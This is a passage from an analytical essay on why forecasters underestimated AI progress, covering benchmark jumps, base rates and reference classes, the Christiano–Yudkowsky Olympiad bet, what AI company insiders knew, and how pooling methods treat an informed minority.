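|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Rest of 2025 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
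| January to September 2026 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 1.9 |

The o3 jump remains after every correction, but the apparent jump in 2026 may be much smaller than it looks. The rescaling probably overcorrects, though. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports a score of 50% on the first version, which rescales to 87%. Claude Fable 5, a newer model with a higher score on Epoch AI's general index, got the same 87% on the second version. The true gain in 2026 was probably between the two estimates, but that range assumes the tests were comparable. Epoch AI's current set-up lets a model run Python code and use up to a million tokens, or pieces of text, per problem, and Costa warns that a larger budget can raise the same model's score.

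The revision also affects the size of the LEAP panelists' measured error, because the 94% score and their forecasts are for different versions of the test. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on the version they had been asked about, while the experts' median forecasts for 2025 and 2027 implied about 33% for that month. That is 0.7 units too low, a clear miss but much smaller than the gap of more than 2.5 units between 94% and the experts' forecast for the end of 2027.

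A jump on one benchmark doesn't require a jump in general ability. On Epoch AI's general index, o3 scored only about four points above o1, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. That was the normal pace for reasoning models. FrontierMath's problems happened to be at a difficulty where this much progress raised the score a lot.

Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented recent jump, at least in hacking. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can exploit a known software flaw. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, was about three months ahead. Many early comparisons found little difference between the two, partly because they used an older version of Mythos and partly because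 both models scored near the maximum on the available tests.

It is much less clear that Mythos was a jump in finding flaws. Epoch AI reports that 21 large organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious flaws in June 2026, more than three and a half times the monthly record from before Mythos's release. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for finding flaws, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones with that much effort. In curl, heavily checked software that people had already searched with other AI tools, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

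Mythos may also have been the start of a faster trend in hacking. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, was far above the earlier trend too, according to Epoch AI. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* cites a UK government assessment that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months before.

The evidence for a jump in general ability is weaker. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, by a forecaster who admits to having "completely failed to anticipate this", uses Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index. Progress became 4.3 times as fast if the trend changed after Claude Opus 4.6, but only 1.9 times as fast if it changed one model earlier. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz relays the writer Ramez Naam's argument that Mythos broke Anthropic's trend but not the industry's, because Claude models had gone from well behind OpenAI's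 to narrowly ahead. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputes that this comparison is meaningful.

Epoch AI's later scores fit Naam's view. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 158.6 in March 2026. At the industry's trend of 14 points a year, the best score would have reached 162.2 by June 9, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the public version of the Mythos model. Fable 5 scored 162.5. A forecaster who had extended that trend would have predicted the model's general score almost exactly but missed how good it was at hacking. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host, argues similarly in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that straight lines on graphs don't rule out huge jumps in practical impact.

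Forecasters can also err by applying a trend measured on one kind of task to another. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), by a forecaster at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes such an error. The author had expected AI's 50% time horizon to be about four times as long on software tasks whose results are easy to check as on METR's tasks, but by March 2026 it seemed to be about 20 times as long. On such tasks, an AI can write its own tests, notice its mistakes and keep fixing them, so one error no longer ruins a long project. The author thinks that once an AI can recover from most mistakes, each doubling of the time horizon becomes easier than the last.

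## Do conservative base rates and poor reference classes explain the error?

In 2022 there was no series of AI scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so anyone forecasting a gold medal had no trend to extend. The usual advice is to start from a base rate, by finding similar past cases and counting how often the event happened. This works well on most subjects, but it can give a very low probability to something that is about to happen, especially if the forecaster counts the wrong cases.

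### Why base rates usually work

In the 1970s, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued that people predict badly because they concentrate on the details of the case in front of them and neglect how similar cases turned out. Kahneman and Dan Lovallo later called focusing on the details of a case the inside view and looking at similar cases the outside view. Their 1993 paper *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* describes a team, which included Kahneman, that was writing a school curriculum. The members expected to need between 18 and 30 months. Then one of them, an expert on curricula, estimated from memory that about 40% of other teams had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The expert had already known this but had still given an estimate in the same range as everyone else's. The team finished eight years later.

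Kahneman and Tversky suggested starting from the average for similar cases and moving towards one's own estimate only as far as such estimates have proved reliable. Suppose similar projects took eight years on average, a team expects to take two, and the correlation between teams' estimates and the actual times is 0.2. The corrected forecast is 8 − 0.2 × (8 − 2), or 6.8 years.

The Good Judgment Project taught its volunteers to take the outside view. AI Impacts describes a randomised trial of the project's one-hour training module, which also covered probability and common biases. Philip Tetlock, who ran the project with Barbara Mellers, reports in *Superforecasting* that the training improved accuracy by roughly 10%. The module taught several techniques at once, so we can't tell from the trial how much of the gain came from the outside view.

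### Losing to a rule that never predicts change

The Forecasting Research Institute compared XPT participants' forecasts on the resolved questions with two simple rules, one that always predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters failed to beat either rule, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat trend extrapolation.

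This result counts against the idea that forecasters are simply too conservative. People who do worse than a no-change rule would often have done better by predicting less change, as they would have on direct air capture. The XPT's forecasters expected too much change on some subjects and too little on AI, so predicting more change on every subject would have made many of their forecasts worse.

A forecaster can win a tournament with a habit that fails badly on one subject. Suppose a tournament has 100 yes-or-no questions about whether something will change a lot. Ten are about AI, and four of those changes happen. Only one of the other 90 does. The table shows the average Brier scores, where lower is better, of two forecasters who each give the same probability on every question.

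| Forecaster | 90 other questions | 10 AI questions | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 5% | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| Always says 30% | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.11 |

The 5% forecaster is much better overall but much worse on AI, so a tournament that awards titles for total accuracy would select the worse AI forecaster. Most superforecasters earned their title on geopolitical questions, where the status quo usually holds, so the selection may have favoured people who expect little change. However, real superforecasters vary their probabilities from question to question, and nobody seems to have measured how large this selection effect is.

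### Which past cases should count?

A base rate is only as good as the reference class it comes from, and most events belong to many classes. For example, when the XPT's forecasters considered in October 2022 whether AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025, three contests remained.

One approach is to estimate the chance of an Olympiad gold medal from how long AI had gone without one. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula, the chance of at least one success in the next m tries after n failures in a row is m/(n + m + 1). If we count each of AI's roughly 75 years as a failure, the chance of a gold medal in the next three tries is 3/79, or about 4%. But researchers only set AI this challenge in 2019, and if we count just the three contests since then, the chance is 3/7, or about 43%.

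Past AI milestones are another possible reference class. One XPT team wrote that researchers tend to set tasks that seem impossible and then achieve them within a decade or two. If researchers were equally likely to achieve a goal set in 2019 in any of the following 20 years and hadn't done so after three, they had a 3 in 17 chance, or 18%, of achieving it in the next three.

A reference class of earlier benchmarks gives a much higher probability. SQuAD, GLUE and SuperGLUE were well-known tests of language understanding released between 2016 and 2019. AI matched the human score on all three within two years of their release, and therefore less than two years after its first large gain on each. By Laplace's rule, three successes in three cases give a probability of 80%. A forecaster could have argued that mathematics had just had its own first large gain, because Minerva had made a very large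 one on MATH that June.

A forecaster who classed Olympiad gold with other promised AI breakthroughs would have given it a much lower probability. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took 40. There is no agreed list of such predictions, but if one in 20 comes true on time, the base rate is 5%.

| Past cases | Chance of gold by 2025 |
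|---|---|
| About 75 years of AI without a gold medal | 4% |
| Predictions of imminent breakthroughs, if one in 20 comes true | 5% |
| AI milestones, if they take up to 20 years | 18% |
| Three Olympiads without a gold medal since 2019 | 43% |
| Language benchmarks after their first large gain | 80% |

None of these classes is clearly right. The benchmark class probably overstates AI's chances, because people remember the tests that AI mastered, and the Olympiad requires full proofs of much harder problems than those in MATH. The class of failed predictions understates them, because Simon's forecast failed for reasons that had little to do with the language models of 2022.

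A forecaster can, however, combine several classes. Someone who gave the benchmark class a 5% chance of being the right comparison would get 4 percentage points from it alone (0.05 × 80%). The superforecasters' 2.3% was lower than that, and lower than every figure in the table. A poor reference class could explain a forecast of 4% or 5%, but to reach 2.3%, a forecaster would also have needed a reason to think that this particular goal was out of reach.

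### How often has technology jumped?

For a broader base rate, a forecaster could ask how often any technology has jumped ahead of its trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) tries to measure this. The researchers collected around 90 suggestions of technologies that might have improved abruptly, looked for historical data, and ended up with 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic.

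They measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. In an example from AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, a technology stands at 600 units and has been improving by 2 units a year. Five years later, a new invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years. The researchers counted jumps of at least ten years and called those of at least 100 years large. They called a jump robust if, in their judgment, it clearly departed from a well-established trend.

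They found 88 jumps equal to at least ten years of earlier progress. Of these, 39 were large and 14 were both large and robust. One of the biggest was nuclear weapons, which increased the energy released per unit of weight by about 7,000 years of earlier progress. On average, a trend had 0.001 large, robust jumps a year, and 1.4% of new data points were such jumps.

Both rates are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. The counts also depend on the curve used to extend the trend. The tonnage of Royal Navy ships jumped 11 times relative to a linear or exponential trend, but never relative to a steeper, hyperbolic one.

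The XPT superforecasters' probabilities weren't clearly below even these rates. From October 2022 to July 2025, a rate of 0.001 a year gives a probability of about 0.3%, and treating each of the three Olympiads as a new data point gives about 4%. The superforecasters gave gold a 2.3% probability, which is between the two, and their probabilities for the MATH, MMLU and QuALITY results were higher than both.

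But the surprises in AI were much smaller than the jumps that AI Impacts counted. Hypermind's forecasters had expected MATH scores to rise by about 0.65 units of log-odds a year, so the gain of 2.6 units up to Minerva was four years of expected progress in less than one. This put AI roughly three years ahead of their schedule, well short of the ten years AI Impacts required to count a jump. AlexNet, the image-recognition system that helped start the boom in deep learning in 2012, didn't qualify either, nor did any advance in chess programs between 1984 and 2018. A forecaster could correctly conclude from the study that hundred-year leaps are rare and still miss the MATH score by 38 percentage points.

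The study also contains evidence that a jump can begin a period of faster progress. The record temperature for superconductivity rose by 0.41 kelvin a year until researchers discovered a new family of materials in the 1980s, and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterward. Flight speed records rose by 16 miles per hour a year before one aircraft's record in 1956 and by 129 miles per hour a year after it. A forecaster who considered only how often jumps occur would miss these changes in the rate of progress.

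### Christiano and Yudkowsky

A long-running dispute about AI is over which of these histories is the right guide. Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training AI models from human feedback, expects progress to be continuous. In a debate over Christiano's essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed his prediction that the world economy will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* explains that progress can be continuous even if the gap between very powerful and incredibly powerful AI is short, provided that capability rises without sudden jumps.

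Christiano's main reason is that people improve whatever they are trying to improve. If many groups compete to make AI useful, someone will usually build a slightly worse version of any system first, and that version will already have large effects. Features that nobody is optimising can change abruptly. He explains the large gap between chimpanzees and humans this way, since evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to build power stations.

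Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, replies that a system with 95% of the technology may have almost none of the impact. The prototypes the Wright brothers built before their first successful aeroplane didn't fly under power at all. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, added only a little to existing AI methods, yet it broke the trend in Go. In Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander summarises a related point, that progress may look gradual afterwards, once people know what to plot, even if it didn't look gradual at the time.

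In a later discussion with Yudkowsky and Cotra, Christiano said that progress on Go could be so fast because people had invested so little in the game before. This makes the theory harder to test, but it gives forecasters something to look for. A jump is more likely on a neglected problem that suddenly attracts money and talent than on one that already had plenty of both.

AI Impacts' data give Christiano some support. Of 16 trends in a product feature, such as ship size, 13 contained a jump of at least ten years. Of six trends that came closer to measuring what people wanted from a product, only two did, and neither jump was large. Six trends are too few to settle the matter, and it isn't obvious which group an AI benchmark belongs to, because companies try to raise benchmark scores but customers generally don't buy models to solve Olympiad problems.

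Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a question on which their views led to different predictions, and settled on whether an AI would win gold at the International Math Olympiad. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) put the probability at 8% for the contests from 2022 to 2025, while Yudkowsky had said at least 16%. Christiano wrote in a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he had initially said less than 4%. He raised his estimate to 8% after looking at actual problems and medal thresholds.

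Other people who examined the details gave higher probabilities. A former Olympiad silver medallist, replying to Christiano, argued that existing software could probably solve most geometry problems once someone had translated them into algebra, and gave better than even odds that AI could solve the easiest combinatorics problems by 2024. AI would then need perhaps one more problem of medium difficulty, and it had four contests in which to get an easy set. Another commenter said 30% on intuition alone. Traders on Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, put the probability at 58% before one of them bet it down to 40%.

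Before the result was known, Christiano calculated that gold would be twice as likely on Yudkowsky's figures as on his own, which is one bit of evidence in Yudkowsky's favour. No gold would be about 1.1 times as likely on Christiano's figures, or an eighth of a bit in his favour. He said gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and would be a sign that his error bars were too narrow. But he also thought the bet was weak evidence about whether trends are a good guide, because this question had almost no trend to follow.

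AI won gold in July 2025, and Christiano conceded. The way it happened was less favourable to Yudkowsky than the result. Google DeepMind's systems had reached silver standard a year earlier, one point short of gold, so anyone watching in 2024 could see the gold medal coming. OpenAI also didn't take the medallist's route through specialised solvers. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes an OpenAI researcher as saying that the model did not rely on a "narrow, task-specific methodology". The higher forecasts were better, but the reasoning behind them was not necessarily right.

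### The reasons forecasters gave

If base rates caused the low forecasts, forecasters should have mentioned them. XPT teams had to summarise their members' arguments, and Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute published many of these summaries. The published summaries concern long-range questions, such as when advanced AI will arrive, so they are only indirect evidence about the benchmarks and the Olympiad.

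Some teams did use base rates. One attributed its disagreement to "projecting from very recent trends compared to taking the long view". Members who took the long view pointed out that people had been making optimistic predictions about AI for about 75 years. Other teams mentioned the inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 or said that AI experts had usually been much too optimistic. One team, citing overconfidence and earlier mistakes, advised against giving much weight to Yudkowsky, whose probability of Olympiad gold was about seven times the superforecasters'.

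One of these arguments used a particularly poor reference class. A team cited Dillon's review of Metaculus questions as evidence that the site is too optimistic about technology, but those questions typically had short deadlines. A development can miss a short deadline and still arrive long before the date in a ten-year forecast.

Many of the other reasons weren't base rates. Several teams wrote that deep learning had fundamental limits and that human-level AI would need a new breakthrough. One added that earlier approaches to AI had also improved rapidly until they reached their limits, and that nobody on the steep part of an S-shaped curve can tell where it will flatten. But some teams also wrote that machine learning kept reaching milestones sooner than expected, and one warned that most of its members "might drastically underestimate the near-future advances of AI".

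The Forecasting Research Institute looked more closely at such disagreements in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. In April and May 2023 it brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, and the 11 concerned participants were all domain experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups also had to look for short-term questions, mostly resolving by 2030, whose answers would change their minds.

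Hardly anyone changed their mind. The sceptics' median probability of catastrophe went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. The institute expected the answer to the best short-term question to close only about 5% of the gap.

Both sides used a kind of outside view. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from what happened to other species when a more intelligent one arrived, as when humans reached new continents and many large mammals died out. These starting points were so far apart that eight weeks of evidence about AI itself made little difference. The sceptics also distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps and said they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous abilities,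 but a forecaster who waits for such demonstrations will usually predict them too late.

But the sceptics also expected AI to become very capable. They gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, slightly more than the concerned group's 88%. The two groups differed far more about what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. The belief that the world changes slowly seems to have affected forecasts about society much more than long-range forecasts about AI capability.

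LEAP's panelists also had to explain their forecasts, and Murphy and colleagues analysed 1.7 million words of these explanations. Of the superforecasters' explanations, 47% ran to more than 100 words, compared with 25% of the experts'. On mathematics, where LEAP's largest misses occurred, panelists with low forecasts mostly gave reasons specific to the case, such as scarce training data. Base rates therefore look like a weaker explanation for LEAP's errors than for the XPT's, although the panelists' written reasons don't prove what led them to their forecasts.

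### Is "the outside view" one method?

Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo “Outside View”*, argues that “outside view” now covers too many things. Kahneman and Lovallo used the term to mean using statistics from a set of closely similar cases. Kokotajlo says people now also use it for extending a trend, deferring to experts or markets, averaging several methods, and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. By his rough estimate, only about 20% of uses involve a reference class. People then trust the other methods because reference classes have a good record, even though those methods haven't shown the same success.

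The criticism fits some of the XPT's arguments. The curriculum expert could remember several finished projects of the same kind and knew the range of their completion times. "AI predictions have usually been too optimistic" is a much looser claim, because it doesn't specify which predictions to count, how many there were or how late the predicted events came. Nobody can tell whether it supports a probability of 2% or 20%.

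Some readers defended the term "outside view" in reviews of Kokotajlo's essay. One said that remembering to take the outside view had often improved their predictions, and that people misusing a term is a poor reason to abandon it. Another saw a real distinction between reasoning from patterns and reasoning from mechanisms, whatever people call it.

Forecasters who start from a detailed story of rapid change also have a mixed record. Kokotajlo's own 2021 scenario was partly wrong, and the XPT's experts were far too hopeful about climate technology. A superforecaster who had heard many such stories had good reason to give the next one less weight. The difficulty in 2022 was deciding how much less, and no one can work that out from a vague memory of failed predictions. Kokotajlo proposes that forecasters state their method and, if they use a reference class, name it. Other forecasters can then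 check the count or propose a better class.

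## Do insiders know more, and does averaging hide what they know?

People at AI companies sometimes see results before they are published, so they don't need a reference class to forecast them. One explanation for the low forecasts is that forecasters listened too little to these insiders. This explanation combines three claims, each with quite different evidence: that AI specialists forecast AI better than generalists do, that company insiders hold useful private information, and that pooling many forecasts throws this information away.

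### Do AI specialists forecast AI better?

The best evidence that insiders know more comes from the XPT. The Forecasting Research Institute found that domain experts gave the four AI results an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% from superforecasters. For each result, the experts' probability was 2.2 to 3.7 times the superforecasters', and multiplying the four ratios gives about 65. If the questions were independent, someone who trusted the two groups equally in 2022 should now put about 98% of their trust in the experts. If one cause drove all four results, only the ratio for the least likely result, Olympiad gold, should count, and the figure falls to about 79%.

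Even 79% is a large shift, but it applies only to AI. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all resolved questions, and the experts did worse on climate technology because they were too optimistic. Another check will come in 2030, when one XPT question resolves based on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

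Being an AI researcher doesn't seem to be enough to forecast AI progress well. The conference researchers predicted that AI would first solve a famous open mathematics problem in about 2054, which was further off than the forecast from LEAP's mixed panel of experts, though the two surveys are only roughly comparable. A researcher can know a lot about one technique without following how fast the whole field is moving.

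Sarma and colleagues write that machine learning researchers had become better calibrated by the second year of Steinhardt's project, while superforecasters still underestimated progress. The evidence on researchers comes mainly from one researcher, Steinhardt. Todd also ranks experts above superforecasters over the 18 months to October 2026. But on LEAP's questions about FrontierMath and time horizons, the two groups' medians were nearly the same. Experts may have had a real advantage in 2022 that mostly disappeared once superforecasters had used the new models themselves.

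### What companies knew first

Companies already had some results while outsiders were still forecasting them. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, when the XPT had more than two months left, but didn't release it until March 2023. The Hypermind participant who learned GPT-4's MMLU score early chose not to forecast on that question, which was honest but meant the crowd didn't benefit from the information. OpenAI had probably also measured o3's FrontierMath score before some of AI Digest's early respondents answered.

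Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed an unreleased model, "Model 2", that outsiders forecasting that summer hadn't known about. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of whether a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Model 2 may have been specialised for internal work, so this doesn't show that it was better at everything.

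Private data can also help a forecaster tell a one-time jump in capability from a change in the rate of progress. Based on public models alone, which were most of what outsiders had to go on, Mowshowitz thinks one could argue that Anthropic made a single leap with Mythos and otherwise progressed at the same rate as before. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models makes that much harder to argue, and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times the old rate to 1.9. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* considers whether the Mythos jump was temporary, caused by an unusually large training run. The answer depends on how much computing power Anthropic used, which could only be guessed from the company's total supply.

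*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small METR team took a much closer look at Anthropic's research over 11 weeks. The team reviewed the performance of unreleased models, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic's pace on well-defined tasks had roughly doubled, and the team tentatively attributed about 80% of that acceleration to help from AI. Estimates of the new pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. Including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4 times.

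The finding surprised people who follow AI professionally. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, had published new forecasts less than three months earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that METR's findings imply a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone. Their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 at less than 4%.

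Mowshowitz doesn't think it should have been a surprise. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had published an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, and people at the AI companies had been saying publicly that progress was accelerating. On this view, outsiders had already been told the conclusion and lacked only the evidence, but they didn't believe what they were told.

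Private results help most with short-range questions. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, someone who learns of a model three months before the public knows of a time horizon about 1.8 times as long as the best public one. That could settle a question that closes next month, but it helps only a little with a question about 2030. An OpenAI employee who had used GPT-4 in October 2022 still had no result showing that AI would win Olympiad gold within three years. Unpublished scores therefore explain much less of forecasters' miss on Olympiad gold than of their miss on MMLU.

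### The record of company leaders

If outsiders didn't believe insiders, they may have had good reason. The leaders of AI companies did fairly well in Todd's scoring. They were the main group to expect too much, but only by a little. A forecaster who assumed that whatever these leaders promised in six months would arrive in six to 18 months would have done well.

This rule is hard to apply to longer forecasts. A six-month prediction that comes true after 18 months is one year late, but it has also taken three times as long as predicted. A five-year prediction might therefore be up to one year late if delays stay the same length, or up to ten years late if they grow in proportion to the forecast.

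In one well-known failed prediction, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. It wasn't, at least across the software industry, though Amodei later said that this had come true inside Anthropic. If so, he was roughly right about what AI could do and wrong about how quickly everyone else would use it. An insider can easily make this mistake, because the people around them have the best models and know how to use them.

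AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts this as one of four failures among the five predictions it had settled by September. The others were Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Geoffrey Hinton's that AI would make radiologists obsolete. The one success was the prediction of Olympiad gold. But the site sets out to record the "loudest" predictions, so it is likely to leave out a chief executive who expects steady improvement next year. Even without that selection, one success in five is consistent with a true success rate from about 1% to 70%.

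Vague predictions also leave more to the grader's judgment. AI 2027 described the coding AIs of 2025 as functioning "more like employees", and its authors later judged that passage fairly accurate, noting that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was bringing in over $500 million a year by September 2025. AI Forecast Ledger marked Altman's similar prediction as a miss. A reader could reasonably accept both verdicts, since programmers used agents heavily while most other workers did not.

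Better evidence would come from leaders who gave dates and probabilities and kept revising them. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* notes that most famous people in AI do neither, though Amodei is an exception. Amodei could see Anthropic's unpublished results throughout 2025, but he still pushed back his expected date for AI that can do most cognitive work, as did outsiders, including the Metaculus community and several independent forecasters. From January to April 2026, everyone in the comparison who revised their date made it earlier.

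### Reasons to exaggerate, and to keep quiet

AI companies benefit when investors, recruits and governments believe that powerful AI is close. That is a good reason to discount their leaders' predictions, though we can't tell from this alone by how much. Leaders may also sincerely expect too much, since people who doubt a technology are less likely to found a company to build it.

But companies sometimes have reasons to say less than they know. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with the private version of the report, which METR read. That version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up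 of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement matched Anthropic's best estimate, but most readers would not have guessed how close that estimate was to two.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A company that sets its own thresholds has some incentive to interpret borderline evidence as falling short of them. Competition also gives companies a reason to withhold information, and Anthropic told METR that it had removed information that could help other AI developers move faster. The details that would most improve outsiders' forecasts may often be the ones a company most wants to hide from rivals.

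Insiders can also be wrong about their own work. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a survey of the company's staff provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because the sample was small and the questions were coarse and poorly framed. METR had also found it difficult in previous research to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

A biased survey can still measure growth accurately if the bias stays constant. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) uses surveys in which Anthropic's employees estimated how much AI sped up their coding. Their estimate rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months, so the extra speed (the estimate minus 1) rose 12-fold, from 0.25 to 3. If employees had exaggerated the extra speed threefold both times, the true figures would be about 0.08 and 1, which is still a 12-fold rise.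 The surveys would badly overstate the speedup but still give the right growth rate, a doubling about every two months.

Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, discounted both numbers, setting the speed-up at 2 instead of 4 and the doubling time at five months. The longer doubling time partly corrected for Mythos being ahead of the long-term trend and partly reflected deference to colleagues who expected slower growth. Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration that METR's findings implied in November. If METR is right, even forecasters known for expecting rapid progress discounted the insiders too heavily.

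### How AI 2027 has held up

AI 2027 is a useful comparison because the specialists who wrote it made dozens of specific predictions and keep grading them. They don't have routine access to companies' unpublished results. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) uses a pace of 1 to mean that progress matches the scenario. At a pace of 0.65, an event that the scenario placed 21 months after its April 2025 publication would take about 32 months.

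| Date of grading | Result |
|---|---|
| February 2026 | About 65% of the predicted pace |
| July 2026 | About 75% |
| August 2026 | 70% to 90%, depending on the measures and the method |
| November 2026 | Five months ahead of the scenario on how much AI speeds up AI research |

The February figure combined very different results. AI 2027 had predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 66% of the pace in AI 2027's published graph, but that graph contained an error. The horizon was growing at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the model the graph was meant to show.

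The apparent rise between February and August is partly due to the August grading leaving out the scenario's predictions for mid-2025 benchmarks, including the large miss on SWE-benchVerified. But some of the newer results were ahead of the scenario. AI 2027 predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Todd reports that Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. The November figure covers a single measure and depends on METR's tentative 80%, so it doesn't replace the overall grade.

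Progress at 65% of the predicted pace means that AI 2027 expected it to be about one and a half times as fast as it was. The XPT's superforecasters erred much more in the other direction on Olympiad gold. They expected it to take almost 13 years from the end of the tournament, but it took less than three, so progress was more than four times as fast as they expected. This comparison exaggerates the contrast because it sets the scenario's average result against one of the superforecasters' worst. Todd also points out that AI 2027 described the future its authors thought most likely, which came earlier than their median forecast.

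METR's investigation has since changed the authors' minds more than any other source. Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that, before 2029, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Lifland and colleagues now all expect this in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress. Outsiders evidently give inside information a lot of weight when an independent group has checked it. Nobody yet knows whether this revision was too large.

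### What averaging does to an informed minority

Suppose ten people forecast whether AI will reach some milestone this year. Eight say 2%. The other two have heard about an unreleased model and say 30%. The table shows four ways to combine their forecasts and the log score each would get.

| Method | Pooled forecast | Log score if it happens | Log score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 2.0% | −3.91 | −0.02 |
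| Mean | 7.6% | −2.58 | −0.08 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.6% | −3.32 | −0.04 |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized | 0.7% | −4.93 | −0.01 |

If eight forecasters say 2% and two say 30%, the median is 2%, and it would still be 2% if the two had said 99%. The mean does depend on how high those two forecasts are, and here it is (8 × 2% + 2 × 30%) ÷ 10 = 7.6%. The geometric mean of odds averages everyone's log-odds and converts the result back into a probability. Here the average is (8 × −3.89 + 2 × −0.85) ÷ 10 = −3.28, which converts to 3.6%. Extremizing pushes a pooled forecast away from 50% by multiplying its log-odds by a number above 1. A multiplier of 1.5 changes the log-odds to −4.92 and lowers the forecast to 0.7%.

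If such milestones almost never happen, the median is the better choice of the first two, because the mean scores slightly worse each time one doesn't happen. But the mean has the better expected log score if they happen more than about 4.2% of the time, so the two informed people don't need to be right very often for the mean to be the better choice.

Extremizing makes sense when forecasters have different evidence, though it seems perverse in the example above. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) retells an illustration by Tetlock in which ten advisers each tell the US president that a raid on Osama bin Laden's suspected hideout has a 70% chance of success. If they have all read the same file, the president should still think 70%. If one relies on satellite pictures, another on intercepted messages and a third on an informant, the president should think the chance is higher.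 If the president starts at 50%, ten independent pieces of evidence that would each justify 70% alone would together justify more than 99.9%.

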